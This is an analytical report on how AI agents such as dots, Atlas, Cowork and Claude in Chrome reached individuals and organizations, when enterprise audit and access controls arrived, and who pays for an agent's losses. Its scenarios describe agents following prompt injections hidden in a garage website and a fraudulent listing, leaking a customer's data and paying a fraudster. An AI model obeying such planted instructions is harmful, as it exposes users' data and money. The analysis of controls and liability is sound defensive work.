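OpenAI lists Operator, its first browser agent, alongside ChatGPT among its services for individuals. The company was more cautious with its Atlas browser, training on the pages people visited only if they turned on a separate setting. In late 2025, Anthropic's policy covered data from Claude in Chrome if the user had allowed training. It excluded the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, but included anything the user copied from them into a conversation.

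Organizations also get more control over activity records that a product keeps for its own use. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Computer History, which records what someone does in selected apps and websites so that ChatGPT can use that information later. On Business plans, it is off until an administrator allows it, and each employee must then opt in.

None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic started with individuals to get their data. A developer can learn a lot about an agent without training on records of what it did, for example from complaints, error reports or the number of people who give up on a task. But Anthropic said it would use insights from the Chrome pilot to refine its models, so learning from users and training on their data can overlap.

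### Competition for users

Developers of personal agents have a reason to reach people early, because the first company to reach a user may keep that user for a long time. A dot learns its owner's preferences and remembers past decisions, so switching to another company's agent means teaching a new one from scratch.

Forlini reports that the success of Meta's Muse persuaded the rest of the industry that agents of this kind were the next step. OpenAI launched dots three weeks after Muse, at an event where it released more than 20 products. A source at the company told Forlini that staff had worked long hours to prepare, and that OpenAI had held back most of its major launches for two weeks to announce them together. A company in less of a hurry would probably have spread the launches out.

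In its safety argument for the Chrome pilot, Anthropic also said that the arrival of other browser agents made its work on safeguards "especially urgent." That may well be true, but a company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals could have given the same reason.

Developers are willing to lose money on subscribers to win them. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) estimate in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* that subscriptions bring in only about 10% of Anthropic's revenue. They describe the plans as heavily subsidized but argue that they can still make sense as marketing. For instance, when OpenAI repeatedly reset its users' limits early, the goodwill helped Codex grow and pushed Anthropic to abandon planned cuts to its own subscriptions.

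Competition can also lead developers to pursue organizations. OpenAI is letting organizations use dots at no extra cost until January 13, 2027, and Ortiz suspects the company hopes they will become hooked.

### Which launches fit which explanation?

Each explanation makes a different prediction about who should get an agent first, and the launch record contradicts all of them somewhere.

| Explanation | Prediction | Fits well | Fits badly |
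|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The highest-paying plans come first, personal or corporate | Dots, ChatGPT Work on the web | ChatGPT agent, Cowork, Muse |
| Learning | A small group comes first, and access widens as faults are fixed | Claude in Chrome, dots, workspace agents | ChatGPT Work |
| Purchasing | Organizations adopt late, even if they have access early | Delayed defaults for dots and ChatGPT Work | Claude in Chrome |
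| Training data | Plans that allow training come first, including cheap and free ones | Duet | ChatGPT agent, Sites, dots |
| Competition | Many people get cheap access quickly | Muse, dots on Plus | Claude in Chrome, dots at launch |

Scarce computing power explains OpenAI's 2026 launches well. OpenAI released dots and the web version of ChatGPT Work to expensive plans before cheap ones, and both groups of plans included individuals and organizations. Education customers are a slight exception, because they got Work early even though universities do not usually pay the highest prices.

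Limited computing power is a poor explanation for the rollout of ChatGPT agent, which $20 Plus subscribers had weeks before Enterprise customers. It also fits Cowork poorly, since Anthropic's cheaper individual plan had it a week before Enterprise. If computing power had decided the order, a large company paying for hundreds of employees would not have been last. Missing administrative controls are a likelier cause of those delays, and developers may also have worried about who would pay for an agent's mistakes. Muse is the hardest case to explain because it is mostly free. Meta plans to fund it with a share of the transactions it handles, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A developer with enough money or another source of income can skip the expensive plan.

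Learning from early users fits more of the launches than any other explanation, partly because it predicts so little about who those users will be. It accounts for Anthropic's 1,000 testers, but also for OpenAI's preview of workspace agents, in which the early users were organizations. It explains starting with individuals only when combined with another reason, such as Anthropic's wish to avoid sensitive setups or how quickly one person can sign up.

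Slow purchasing helps explain why organizations adopt agents late, but it doesn't explain well why developers offer agents to them late. A developer could release an agent to everyone on the same day and let organizations take as long as they liked, as OpenAI came close to doing with dots and ChatGPT Work. But for 114 days, Anthropic did not offer Claude in Chrome on enterprise plans, so a company that had completed all its reviews and paperwork still could not have got it on one. Anthropic may have worried less about that wait because many organizations would have been slow to start anyway, but purchasing delays did not cause it.

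The training-data explanation has the weakest support. If developers mainly wanted data, they would start with free and cheap plans, which have far more users, but agents have more often gone to expensive plans first. OpenAI also does not train on data from its small-team plan by default, so if data were the main reason, those customers would have waited with Enterprise. Instead, they got ChatGPT agent at about the same time as Plus subscribers, and got Sites before any individual did. Developers may welcome the right to train on individuals' data, but it does not seem to determine who gets features first.

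Competition explains why developers release features quickly better than it explains the order in which customers get them. OpenAI had good reason to match Muse's low price in September, but it kept dots off its $20 plan for 64 days, apparently because the cost of running dots mattered more than the rivalry. Once that cost fell, OpenAI quickly brought dots to a plan that many more people could afford.

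Duet's launch is harder to explain. Anthropic opened Duet to its cheaper and more expensive individual plans on the same day, which is evidence against the computing power explanation but roughly fits the learning, data and competition explanations. Anthropic's next step could help distinguish between these three. If it offers Duet to small teams, whose data it does not train on by default, before offering it to free users, the data explanation will look even weaker.

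## What must be in place before an organization can switch an agent on?

An organization has access to an agent once an administrator can switch it on, but it is ready for the agent only when its staff can limit what the agent does, reconstruct what it did, and show both to an auditor or regulator. OpenAI's Atlas browser and Anthropic's Cowork became available to organizations long before those organizations could do all of this. Both companies disclosed what was missing and left customers to decide whether to go ahead.

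### Atlas stayed a beta for organizations

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, for Macs in October 2025. It included an agent that could click through websites for the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, individuals could use the browser that day, even on the free plan. Business customers got it as a beta, and Enterprise customers could use it if their administrator allowed it. The agent started as a preview for Plus, Pro and Business only, so Enterprise customers could not use it at launch, even if their administrator had allowed the browser.

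Nine months later, Atlas was still in beta for organizations. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* describes Atlas as generally available to consumers, but invites organizations to evaluate it with "low-risk data." OpenAI told them not to use it with regulated, confidential or production data (the live data a business runs on). It also said that its existing security and compliance commitments to Enterprise customers did not apply to Atlas.

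Atlas was off by default on Enterprise but on by default on Business, where no administrator had to approve it. The Business default fits oddly with OpenAI's advice not to use Atlas for confidential work such as client email, payroll and banking. A six-person firm does most of that work in a browser, yet it got Atlas automatically and would have learned of the advice only if someone there read the help page.

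Organizations did have some protection. OpenAI promised not to train its models on what Business and Enterprise users did in Atlas. Administrators could use device management software to choose which browser extensions employees could install. Enterprise administrators could also turn off the agent and leave the rest of the browser running.

### What the gaps would mean during an incident

OpenAI listed about a dozen things that its Atlas browser did not yet cover, and advised any organization that required one of them to treat the browser as out of scope. Most of them matter mainly when something goes wrong.

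Suppose an insurance company with 400 employees turns Atlas on anyway. A claims handler asks the agent to compare repair quotes, and one garage's website contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and copies a customer's name, address and injury details into a form on that site. Two weeks later, the customer gets a suspicious phone call and complains.

The security team first has to find out what happened, but Atlas sent no records to the Compliance API. It also didn't connect to the monitoring software that collects logs from across a company and raises alerts, or to the tools lawyers use to gather evidence. So nobody got an alert when the agent submitted the form. The team has to borrow the handler's laptop and reconstruct the session from the browsing history, the company's network logs and whatever the handler remembers.

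The browsing history may be gone by then. OpenAI warned that its Enterprise rules on retention and deletion might not cover browsing data, browser memories or the agent's activity. Employees could also clear their own browsing data, which is good for privacy but lets a handler embarrassed by the mistake erase the best record of it. The company also cannot promise that no copy of the customer's details survives in a browser memory if she asks for them to be deleted.

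Next, if the customer lives in Germany, the lawyers will want to know which country her data was held in and which companies handled it. OpenAI did not keep Atlas data in a chosen region, although it does this for some other Enterprise data, so the country may be unclear. The companies are also hard to identify, because OpenAI said that Atlas might use extra search providers that it had not yet documented.

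Once the team identifies the garage's website, it will want to block the site for everyone. Atlas had no blocklist of its own. The company can block the site on its office network, but that does not protect someone working from a café unless their laptop sends its traffic through the company. Administrators can turn off the agent, but the same switch also turns off agent mode in ChatGPT. Atlas also lacked IP allowlists, which let people sign in only from approved network addresses. If the attacker had also stolen the handler's password, the company could not have used an allowlist to keep the attacker out.

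The missing SOC 2 and ISO coverage matters last, because a certificate would not have stopped the agent or helped on the day of the leak. But a regulator or a large client may later ask why the company trusted Atlas with insurance claims. The company would have no independent report to show them, and OpenAI's written advice would count against it.

### Conflicting instructions on access

OpenAI's page also contradicts itself on access controls. In the list of gaps, OpenAI says that Atlas lacks its own role-based access control, beyond a sign-in setting, and its own single sign-on enforcement, and that it has no automated provisioning through SCIM. Further down, OpenAI says administrators can enforce all three. It explains that Atlas uses the workspace's existing single sign-on settings, and that administrators can control access and browser memories by role.

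The most likely explanation is that Atlas inherited the workspace's login and roles but had no finer settings. SCIM's status would still be unclear, because OpenAI mentions it in the question but not in the explanation. SCIM matters most when someone leaves, because the company removes them from its identity system and expects every work account to close. An administrator would have had to test whether that removal also ended a session already open in Atlas.

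The instructions for turning Atlas on also differ. OpenAI tells Enterprise owners in one place to use a switch in their settings, and in another to contact their account team. Such discrepancies are normal for a beta, but a security team that must approve the product needs to know which version is correct.

### Atlas closed before the beta ended

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was retiring its Atlas browser and gave users about 30 days to leave. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that the company was cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI asked administrators to find out whether anyone was using the browser and to warn those users that their history might not transfer. Without Compliance API records, administrators probably had to check which computers had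 Atlas installed, or ask around.

OpenAI still listed the Compliance API as missing from Atlas in the month it announced Atlas's closure. The control lag, the number of days between a feature's first release and the arrival of a given control, therefore can't be calculated for this case. A bank that followed OpenAI's advice and waited for certification probably never used Atlas, while individuals had it for more than nine months.

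The browser's functions moved to ChatGPT's new desktop app, which launched on the day OpenAI announced the closure. The app got better controls sooner than the browser had. On August 6, OpenAI let administrators turn off automatic updates so that they could review each release first, but those who did so became responsible for installing security fixes promptly. On September 3, 56 days after the app's launch, OpenAI added policies for browser and computer use that let administrators set rules for individual websites, restrict uploads and downloads, decide how long an employee's approval of a site lasts, and block particular Mac and Windows programs. With these policies, the insurance company could have blocked the garage's website for everyone in the app.

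### Cowork and its single switch

Anthropic gave organizations Cowork, its agent for working with files on a computer, 11 days after individuals first got it, and it was on by default. A late March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes one switch for the whole organization. Owners who wanted to allow Cowork for only some employees had to contact Anthropic.

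Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Conversation histories stayed on each employee's computer, where administrators could not manage or export them. Anthropic therefore told organizations that needed audit trails for compliance, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads." Such workloads include handling patient files or advising investors, where the law may require an organization to keep records.

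That advice was hard to follow with a single switch. A bank might have been happy for its marketing department, but not its financial advisers, to use Cowork. Unless it made a special arrangement with Anthropic, it had to either leave Cowork off for everyone or trust the advisers to use it only for unregulated work.

Cowork supported OpenTelemetry, an open standard that software uses to report its own activity, so administrators could still track usage, costs and the tools that Claude used. But a company had to set up its own system to receive the reports, and Anthropic warned that they did not replace audit logging. The organization's limits on network access also applied to Cowork, except for web search, which owners had to turn off separately.

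Controls arrived over the next ten months. The table shows the time since January 12, when the first individuals got Cowork, and since January 23, when Enterprise customers got it.

| Control for Cowork | Date in 2026 | Days after launch | Days after Enterprise release |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off switch for the whole organization | January 23 | 11 | 0 |
| Plugin marketplace and plugin controls | February 24 | 43 | 32 |
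| Access by role, team budgets | April 9 | 87 | 76 |
| Access to connected apps by role | May 28 | 136 | 125 |
| Checks on data before Claude receives it | August 5 | 205 | 194 |
| Compliance API coverage, in beta | About August 11 | About 211 | About 200 |
| Security center and further access controls | November 5 | 297 | 286 |

The April release mattered most for everyday management. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, Enterprise administrators could now turn Cowork on for chosen teams and limit Claude to reading from a connected app. More detailed activity reports recorded which files Claude read or modified and whether a person had approved each action or it had gone through automatically.

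Anthropic says it built these controls because companies that had tried Cowork in one team wanted to spread it to others, and then needed to know who should have access, how to limit spending and how to see what was happening. These organizations helped Anthropic design the controls by using Cowork without them. If Anthropic had finished the controls before letting any organization use Cowork, it might have built them more slowly or built the wrong ones.

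### Compliance records came last

Anthropic declared Cowork generally available on the day of the April release, although the Compliance API still did not cover it. In May, Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced 28 integrations that use the API to pull chats, uploaded files and projects, but it did not list Cowork sessions. DataGrail, whose privacy software connects to the API, advised customers in *Claude Compliance* not to use Cowork where they needed compliance logging.

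Coverage arrived in August. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a full transcript of each session, with the user's prompts, Claude's responses, the tools it used, timestamps and the employee's verified identity. The announcement is undated, so the date in the table comes from Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), which dates the Claude Code records to August 11. Anthropic announced coverage for both products together, so the date is probably right for Cowork too.

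Hyrax, which sells code review software and so has a reason to stress what the records lack, reports that customers who have turned on Anthropic's settings for health data get no Claude Code records. It also reports that customers who manage their own encryption keys see a list of empty sessions, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a working log. If the same limits apply to Cowork, hospitals still lack the records that other companies have had since August.

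Someone also has to interpret the transcript. Hyrax points out that when an agent works under an employee's login, the record shows what it did but does not establish whether anyone authorized it. In the insurance case, a transcript would show the agent filling in the garage's form, but someone would have to read it closely to work out whether the instruction came from the handler or the website.

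Records help after a leak, but another control from August could prevent one. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes this control, in which a company's own server inspects every prompt and tool result before Claude receives it. The server could keep a claim file from reaching Claude. It could also look for hidden instructions in a web page, though it would have to recognize them. On November 5, Anthropic listed the feature again among its new security tools for Enterprise, several of which were still in beta.

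Team customers have fewer controls than Enterprise customers, because Anthropic offers role-based access and Compliance API records only on Enterprise plans. A ten-person accounting firm on the Team plan got Cowork on the same day as a multinational bank, and it was on by default for both. By November the firm had the activity reports and plugin controls, but it still lacked the two Enterprise features, which the bank's compliance department would have asked for first. To get them, the firm would have to pay for at least 20 Enterprise seats.

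### Why compliance takes months

Developers can write a settings page quickly, but some of the other things an organization needs take a long time no matter how many engineers work on them.

SOC 2 reports are the clearest case. For a Type I report, an accountant checks whether a company's controls are well designed on a single date. For a Type II report, which large customers usually prefer, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The company has to keep evidence throughout that period, such as records of who had access and how staff handled incidents. The accountant then needs more time to test the evidence and write the report, so an agent that launched last week can't have a Type II report yet.

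Agents change much faster than accountants can report on them, so by the time a customer reads about the controls around one version, employees may be using another. If OpenAI had started a six-month observation period for Atlas in January 2026, it would have ended at the end of June, and the report would have arrived at about the time OpenAI announced that it was closing the browser. A company with an annual SOC 2 report can save some work by adding a new product to the next one, but the accountant still needs evidence from a product that has been running for a while.

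Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a hospital also generally needs a Business Associate Agreement with any vendor that handles patient information, setting out how the vendor will protect it. The agreement may not cover every feature of a product. On August 25, 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced tasks that start automatically when something happens, such as a new email arriving. Customers of its healthcare plan can use these tasks, but not with patient information, because the agreement does not cover them. A hospital therefore has to check each new feature, even after it has approved the product.

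Anthropic introduced a version of its Enterprise plan for health data on January 12, 2026, the day it launched Cowork. Since July 14, eligible administrators have been able to review the agreement and turn on the required settings themselves. They no longer have to wait for Anthropic's staff, but the hospital's lawyers still have to read the agreement.

OpenAI designed its Compliance API partly for finance, healthcare, law and government, where organizations have to log what they do and show the logs to auditors. American brokerages, for instance, must keep many of their business communications for at least three years. If an agent writes to a client, the firm's email system should keep the message. But the instruction that prompted it may exist only in the agent's history, which in Cowork's early months was stored on one employee's laptop.

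Some organizations want the AI company to store none of their data. This conflicts with safety monitoring, because a developer can hardly spot a stolen employee login or an agent attacking other systems if it keeps no record of what its models are doing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the customer controls the cloud storage that holds the records. More than 100 customers helped develop it, including banks, hospitals and law firms. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the fall, and in the meantime let eligible customers use its Fable 5 and 5.1 models without data retention. A customer that cannot accept either arrangement cannot switch the product on.

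Finally, the organization does its own security and legal review. OpenAI's and Anthropic's release notes show when each control was released but not how long customers then took to approve the agent, so they don't show the full wait.

OpenAI gave Enterprise administrators two weeks before ChatGPT Work turned on automatically, which is the nearest thing to a standard review time. It gave them about the same for a new version of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026 and for a new voice mode in July. An agent that can act in connected apps surely needs a longer review than a more natural speaking voice, so the period looks like a convention, and OpenAI probably did not base it on how long reviews take. Administrators can find a setting and turn it off within two weeks, but a bank is unlikely to finish a legal review in that time.

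### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner, a research firm that advises many corporate technology departments, told organizations to block AI browsers for now. Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’* names the analysts as Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts. Their definition of AI browsers included Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Both have a sidebar that can summarize what the user is viewing and an agent that can carry out tasks on websites.

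Gartner objected to both the sidebar and the agent. The sidebar can send open tabs and browsing history to the developer's servers, and a company cannot get that data back. The agent can follow hidden instructions, give a password to a fake website, or book the wrong flight by mistake. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their compulsory security training. It recommended that organizations block the browsers until they could manage the risks adequately, and thought the most cautious might have to block them for longer.

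For a bank or a hospital, Gartner's advice was hardly more restrictive than OpenAI's own. OpenAI had already told organizations to keep regulated and confidential data out of Atlas, and a bank employee can do little in a work browser without handling one or the other. Gartner's advice was more restrictive than OpenAI's for companies with less sensitive work, which might have benefited from a careful pilot.

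Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last. He recommended assessing the AI services behind each browser so that organizations could adopt some under supervision. He disagrees with Gartner only in part. According to a notice from the University of Hong Kong's data protection office, Gartner also called for risk assessments and strict policies, but thought the risks might outweigh the benefits even then.

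Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* objects to the ban on much broader grounds. It argues that an employee who pastes a confidential document into an ordinary chatbot leaks it just as thoroughly as a browser sidebar would, and that hidden instructions can mislead any agent, in a browser or not. Companies also already have agents in Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom, which they cannot realistically ban. The article predicts that employees will find ways around a ban, as they have with earlier ones. It recommends security tools made for AI agents instead and names several products, so its argument against bans also encourages companies to buy such tools.

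The article is right that these risks are not unique to browsers, but a ban can still make sense. A browser agent can access whatever its user is logged in to, and it reads pages that any stranger can write. An assistant that summarizes a company's own meetings has less access and less exposure to strangers' text. Gartner was also recommending a pause, and a company can sensibly refuse one risky product while it decides what to do about the others.

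Atlas's closure gave the critics a better argument than they had in December. A company that had blocked Atlas by name had to decide again seven months later, when the ChatGPT desktop app offered similar functions and some employees may already have been using it for other work. Rules about which websites an agent may use, or which actions need approval, last longer than a list of banned products. OpenAI did not offer such rules for Atlas, so banning it in December 2025 was more reasonable than banning the desktop app would be now. But better settings meet only part of Gartner's condition, because they limit the damage from hidden instructions without stopping an agent from following them.

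### Do missing controls explain late releases?

OpenAI and Anthropic both released agents to organizations before the compliance controls were ready. Enterprise administrators could turn on Atlas on its first day, although it never got those controls. They got Cowork 11 days after individuals did. Its controls were not ready until August at the earliest, when its sessions appeared in the Compliance API about 200 days after organizations got access.

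They may each have had a lower standard, such as a way to turn the agent off for the whole organization. Both products met that standard when organizations got them. Building a switch and writing a help page could explain a delay of days or a few weeks, which fits Cowork and might fit the 22 days that Enterprise customers waited for ChatGPT agent. It would not explain the 114-day delay for Claude in Chrome.

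Claude in Chrome is the best evidence that controls can delay a release. The control lag for its off switch and site lists is 114 days, but no organization on a Team or Enterprise plan had to use the extension without them. The controls may not have caused the delay, though, since Anthropic was also making Claude more resistant to hidden instructions and most individuals were waiting too.

Missing controls explain much better than access lag why organizations start using agents late. A design agency and a brokerage have the same 11-day access lag for Cowork. The agency, with no special duty to keep records, could reasonably have started using it in January. If the brokerage followed Anthropic's advice, it had to keep Cowork away from regulated work until at least August, and then had to decide whether to rely on records that were still in beta.

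Small teams tend to get an agent before the safeguards are in place. The six-person firm on ChatGPT Business had Atlas from the start without needing an administrator's approval, even though Atlas had the same gaps that would have kept a careful insurer from using it. The firm had nobody to carry out a security review, so it did not have to wait for one.

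## Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

The user usually pays, unless a bank or card issuer refunds the money. OpenAI and Anthropic make customers responsible for what their agents do, and their standard contracts limit most claims to a few months' or a year's fees. Payment and consumer laws can override parts of those contracts, but many of these laws predate software that can make purchases.

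Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a used laptop for up to $2,000. One listing contains a prompt injection, and the agent pays $2,000 to a fraudulent seller who never sends the laptop. How much the buyer gets back depends on where they live, how the agent paid, and whether they are a consumer or a business.

### What individual subscribers agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users "responsible for actions [dots] take" and for any transactions dots carry out for them. Users must also supervise the agent in a way that suits the task, monitor their accounts, and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider.

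In the United States, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make subscribers responsible for "all Actions" that Claude takes for them. Anthropic also tells them not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. This is reasonable advice for a draft email, but subscribers can check a payment that Claude made alone only after the money has gone.

Both companies provide their services "as is", meaning they do not promise that an agent will work properly. They also cap what they would owe if they were liable anyway. For individuals outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the United Kingdom, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the cap at the previous 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more. A subscriber on a $20-a-month plan could therefore recover at most $240 after a year, or $100 if they had subscribed last week to try a new agent.

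Anthropic caps its liability at six months' fees, with the same $100 minimum. Google's general terms of May 2024 were slightly more generous, at 12 months' fees or $200.

A liability cap matters only if the subscriber has a valid claim. OpenAI's terms exclude indirect and consequential losses, so an arbitrator might first have to decide whether $2,000 paid to a fraudster is a direct loss. Anthropic's US terms exclude direct losses too, as far as the law allows.

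Anthropic also requires individuals to indemnify it, which means they must cover its losses and legal costs if their use of Claude leads someone else to make a claim. If a misled agent forwarded messages from the subscriber's sister to a stranger, and she sued Anthropic, the company could seek those costs from the subscriber. A court might refuse to enforce such a promise against a consumer. OpenAI asks only businesses and organizations for an indemnity.

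The companies also handle disputes differently. OpenAI sends individuals to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account. They can still use small claims court, but they cannot join a class action. Anthropic's US consumer terms have no arbitration clause or class-action ban, but they require subscribers to sue in San Francisco. An Ohio resident on a $20 plan could easily spend more on the trip than the $120 the cap allows.

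Shops may refuse responsibility as well. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes Instacart's warning that customers who connect an automated system do so at their own risk.

### What organizations agree to

OpenAI's business agreement covers both ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, according to the scope clause that ConductAtlas (2026) quotes. Anthropic's commercial terms cover both Team and Enterprise customers. A six-person firm therefore starts with much the same contract as a bank, although the bank has lawyers to negotiate better terms.

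In the May 2025 version of the agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would work broadly as their documentation described, a warranty it doesn't give individuals. That version capped each side's liability at 12 months' payments, with exceptions that included gross negligence and willful misconduct. ConductAtlas reports that the current version still has the 12-month cap and requires arbitration. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also cap liability at 12 months' fees and require arbitration, though Anthropic lets individuals go to court.

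Both developers also indemnify organizations, but for a different kind of loss. If a publisher sues a customer because Claude's output infringed its copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment, with some exclusions. Neither developer's standard indemnity covers a payment an agent makes to a fraudster or a claim from someone whose medical records an agent leaked.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement also lifted the exclusion of indirect losses if OpenAI failed to follow its own security measures. This might help a customer after a break-in at OpenAI, but it is less likely to help after a prompt injection, which can succeed while all of OpenAI's systems are working as promised.

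| Standard term | OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | Anthropic, US individuals | OpenAI, organizations | Anthropic, organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on developer's liability | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Cap for previews and betas | No separate cap | No separate cap | No liability | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less |
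| Indemnity from developer | None | None | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Disputes | Arbitration or small claims court | San Francisco courts | Arbitration | Arbitration |

### Previews leave organizations with less

An organization loses its higher liability cap when an agent is a beta or research preview. OpenAI's business terms state that the company "will have no liability" for beta services, and ConductAtlas quotes the same clause from the current document. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for previews to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

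OpenAI gives individuals no warranty for betas, but its terms do not lower the cap on what they can claim. When OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, Enterprise customers got them as a beta. Under the standard contract, a company that switched them on could claim nothing from OpenAI for a loss, while a Pro subscriber could claim at least $100 if OpenAI was liable.

The difference is similar at Anthropic. A company with 500 employees using a research preview could recover at most $1,000 in total, while an individual who had paid $200 a month for six months could recover up to $1,200. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, but a small firm that accepted the standard terms online almost certainly has not.

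### A US individual loses $2,000

The buyer is most likely to get a refund from the bank or card issuer. OpenAI's contract does not reduce the buyer's rights against a bank, and federal law prevents consumers from signing away their protections for electronic transfers.

If the agent paid by credit card, the Truth in Lending Act limits the buyer's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The issuer could argue that the buyer gave the agent authority by giving it the card. The buyer would reply that the agent only had authority to buy a real laptop, and that a criminal chose this payment.

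They may not need to settle that argument, because the same law treats goods that never arrive as a billing error even if the purchase was authorized. The buyer has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement that first shows the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. A credit card is therefore the safest way for an agent to pay, at least for goods that have to be delivered.

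The outcome is much less certain if the agent sent the money from a bank account. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. The regulation defines a person as a human or an organization, which leaves out software, so the bank has to decide whether the consumer made the transfer with a faulty tool or the attacker made it by taking control of the tool.

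The buyer can compare a prompt injection to malware. If malware on someone's laptop transferred money, the owner would have a strong claim that the transfer was unauthorized, even though it came from their own computer. The official commentary on Regulation E also treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the card or login by fraud.

The bank can argue that the agent is like a buyer who falls for a fake listing. People who are tricked into sending money themselves generally have no right to a refund under Regulation E. The same is true when the consumer gave someone a card or login and that person made the transfer, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If a court treated an agent like a relative with a borrowed card, the buyer could lose the whole $2,000.

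Malware seems the better comparison if the agent paid without showing the buyer anything. The comparison is less convincing if the buyer approved the purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, because the bank could point to the record of that approval. It is still unclear how courts will treat either case.

If the transfer was unauthorized, the buyer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. When a card or login has been stolen, a buyer who reports it within two business days of discovering the theft is liable for up to $50, and one who reports it later is liable for up to $500. A buyer who waits more than 60 days after receiving a statement can be liable for all later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. The bank cannot increase these amounts even if the buyer was careless, so letting an agent read an unfamiliar website should not by itself disqualify the buyer from a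 refund.

The bank generally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money, and longer for some transfers.

If the bank refuses, the buyer can seek compensation from OpenAI, but the $240 liability cap makes that barely worth the effort. California law does not let companies limit their liability for intentional wrongdoing, so the cap would not apply in such a case. But releasing an agent with a known weakness and warning users about it probably does not count as intentional wrongdoing.

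### When the seller is honest

When an agent makes a mistake with a real shop, such as ordering two refrigerators instead of one, contract law matters more in deciding whether the customer has to pay for both.

The user probably pays for an agent's unwanted purchase, unless the shop accepts a return. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form, recognizes contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no human reviewed them. The act's official commentary treats such an agent as a tool and says its user is generally responsible for the results. A federal law on electronic signatures also recognizes these contracts, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

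The state act lets individuals undo some errors. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 into an automated store can cancel if the store gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they act promptly and return what they received. But the drafters wrote this rule in 1999 with automated stores in mind, so it addresses a human's error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent and does not clearly cover an error by the customer's own agent.

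An honest shop can also lose money when an agent makes a mistake, for example by paying to ship an item that the buyer then returns. OpenAI caps its total liability to merchants that supply product listings at $1,000. A buyer can cancel a contract obtained by fraud, such as the one with the laptop seller, but that right has little value if the seller has vanished.

### An EU individual loses the same amount

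Under European payment law, who bears a loss depends first on whether the buyer consented to the payment. If they did not, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The buyer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank failed to require a two-step identity check when it should have, the buyer normally bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

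As in the United States, the difficulty is deciding what the buyer agreed to. Approving a specific payment to a specific seller looks like consent, even if the seller lied. A general permission to buy laptops under $2,000 is less clear, because the buyer might have agreed to every payment within the limit or only to payments that carried out the request. It is also unclear whether letting an agent browse unsupervised could amount to gross negligence.

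The buyer has a better contract with OpenAI than an American does. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply in the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, promise "reasonable skill and care" and let consumers sue in their local courts. They set no fixed cap on OpenAI's liability for personal use. OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that its breach of the terms causes or that were reasonably foreseeable when the contract began. OpenAI has warned about prompt injection, so it would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. However, its rule that users are responsible for their dots also applies in Europe, and a court might have to decide whether that rule is fair to consumers.

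The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the EEA and Switzerland capped liability at six months' fees or €100, whichever was more. The cap did not apply where the law forbade one, and consumers could use their local courts.

These protections are weaker for someone who uses a personal account for work. OpenAI's European terms restore the $100 or 12-month cap for business use and require those disputes to be resolved in San Francisco. Anthropic's terms exclude commercial use and deny liability for lost business. A freelance translator in Lyon who buys the laptop for work may therefore have fewer rights than someone who buys it for personal use.

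### The new Product Liability Directive

Stricter European Union rules on defective products take effect this month, although they would probably not help the laptop buyer. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including cloud software. A claimant has to show a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

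The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that is not used professionally, and damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work. Only individuals, not companies, can claim for their own losses, though insurers and representative bodies can sometimes act for them.

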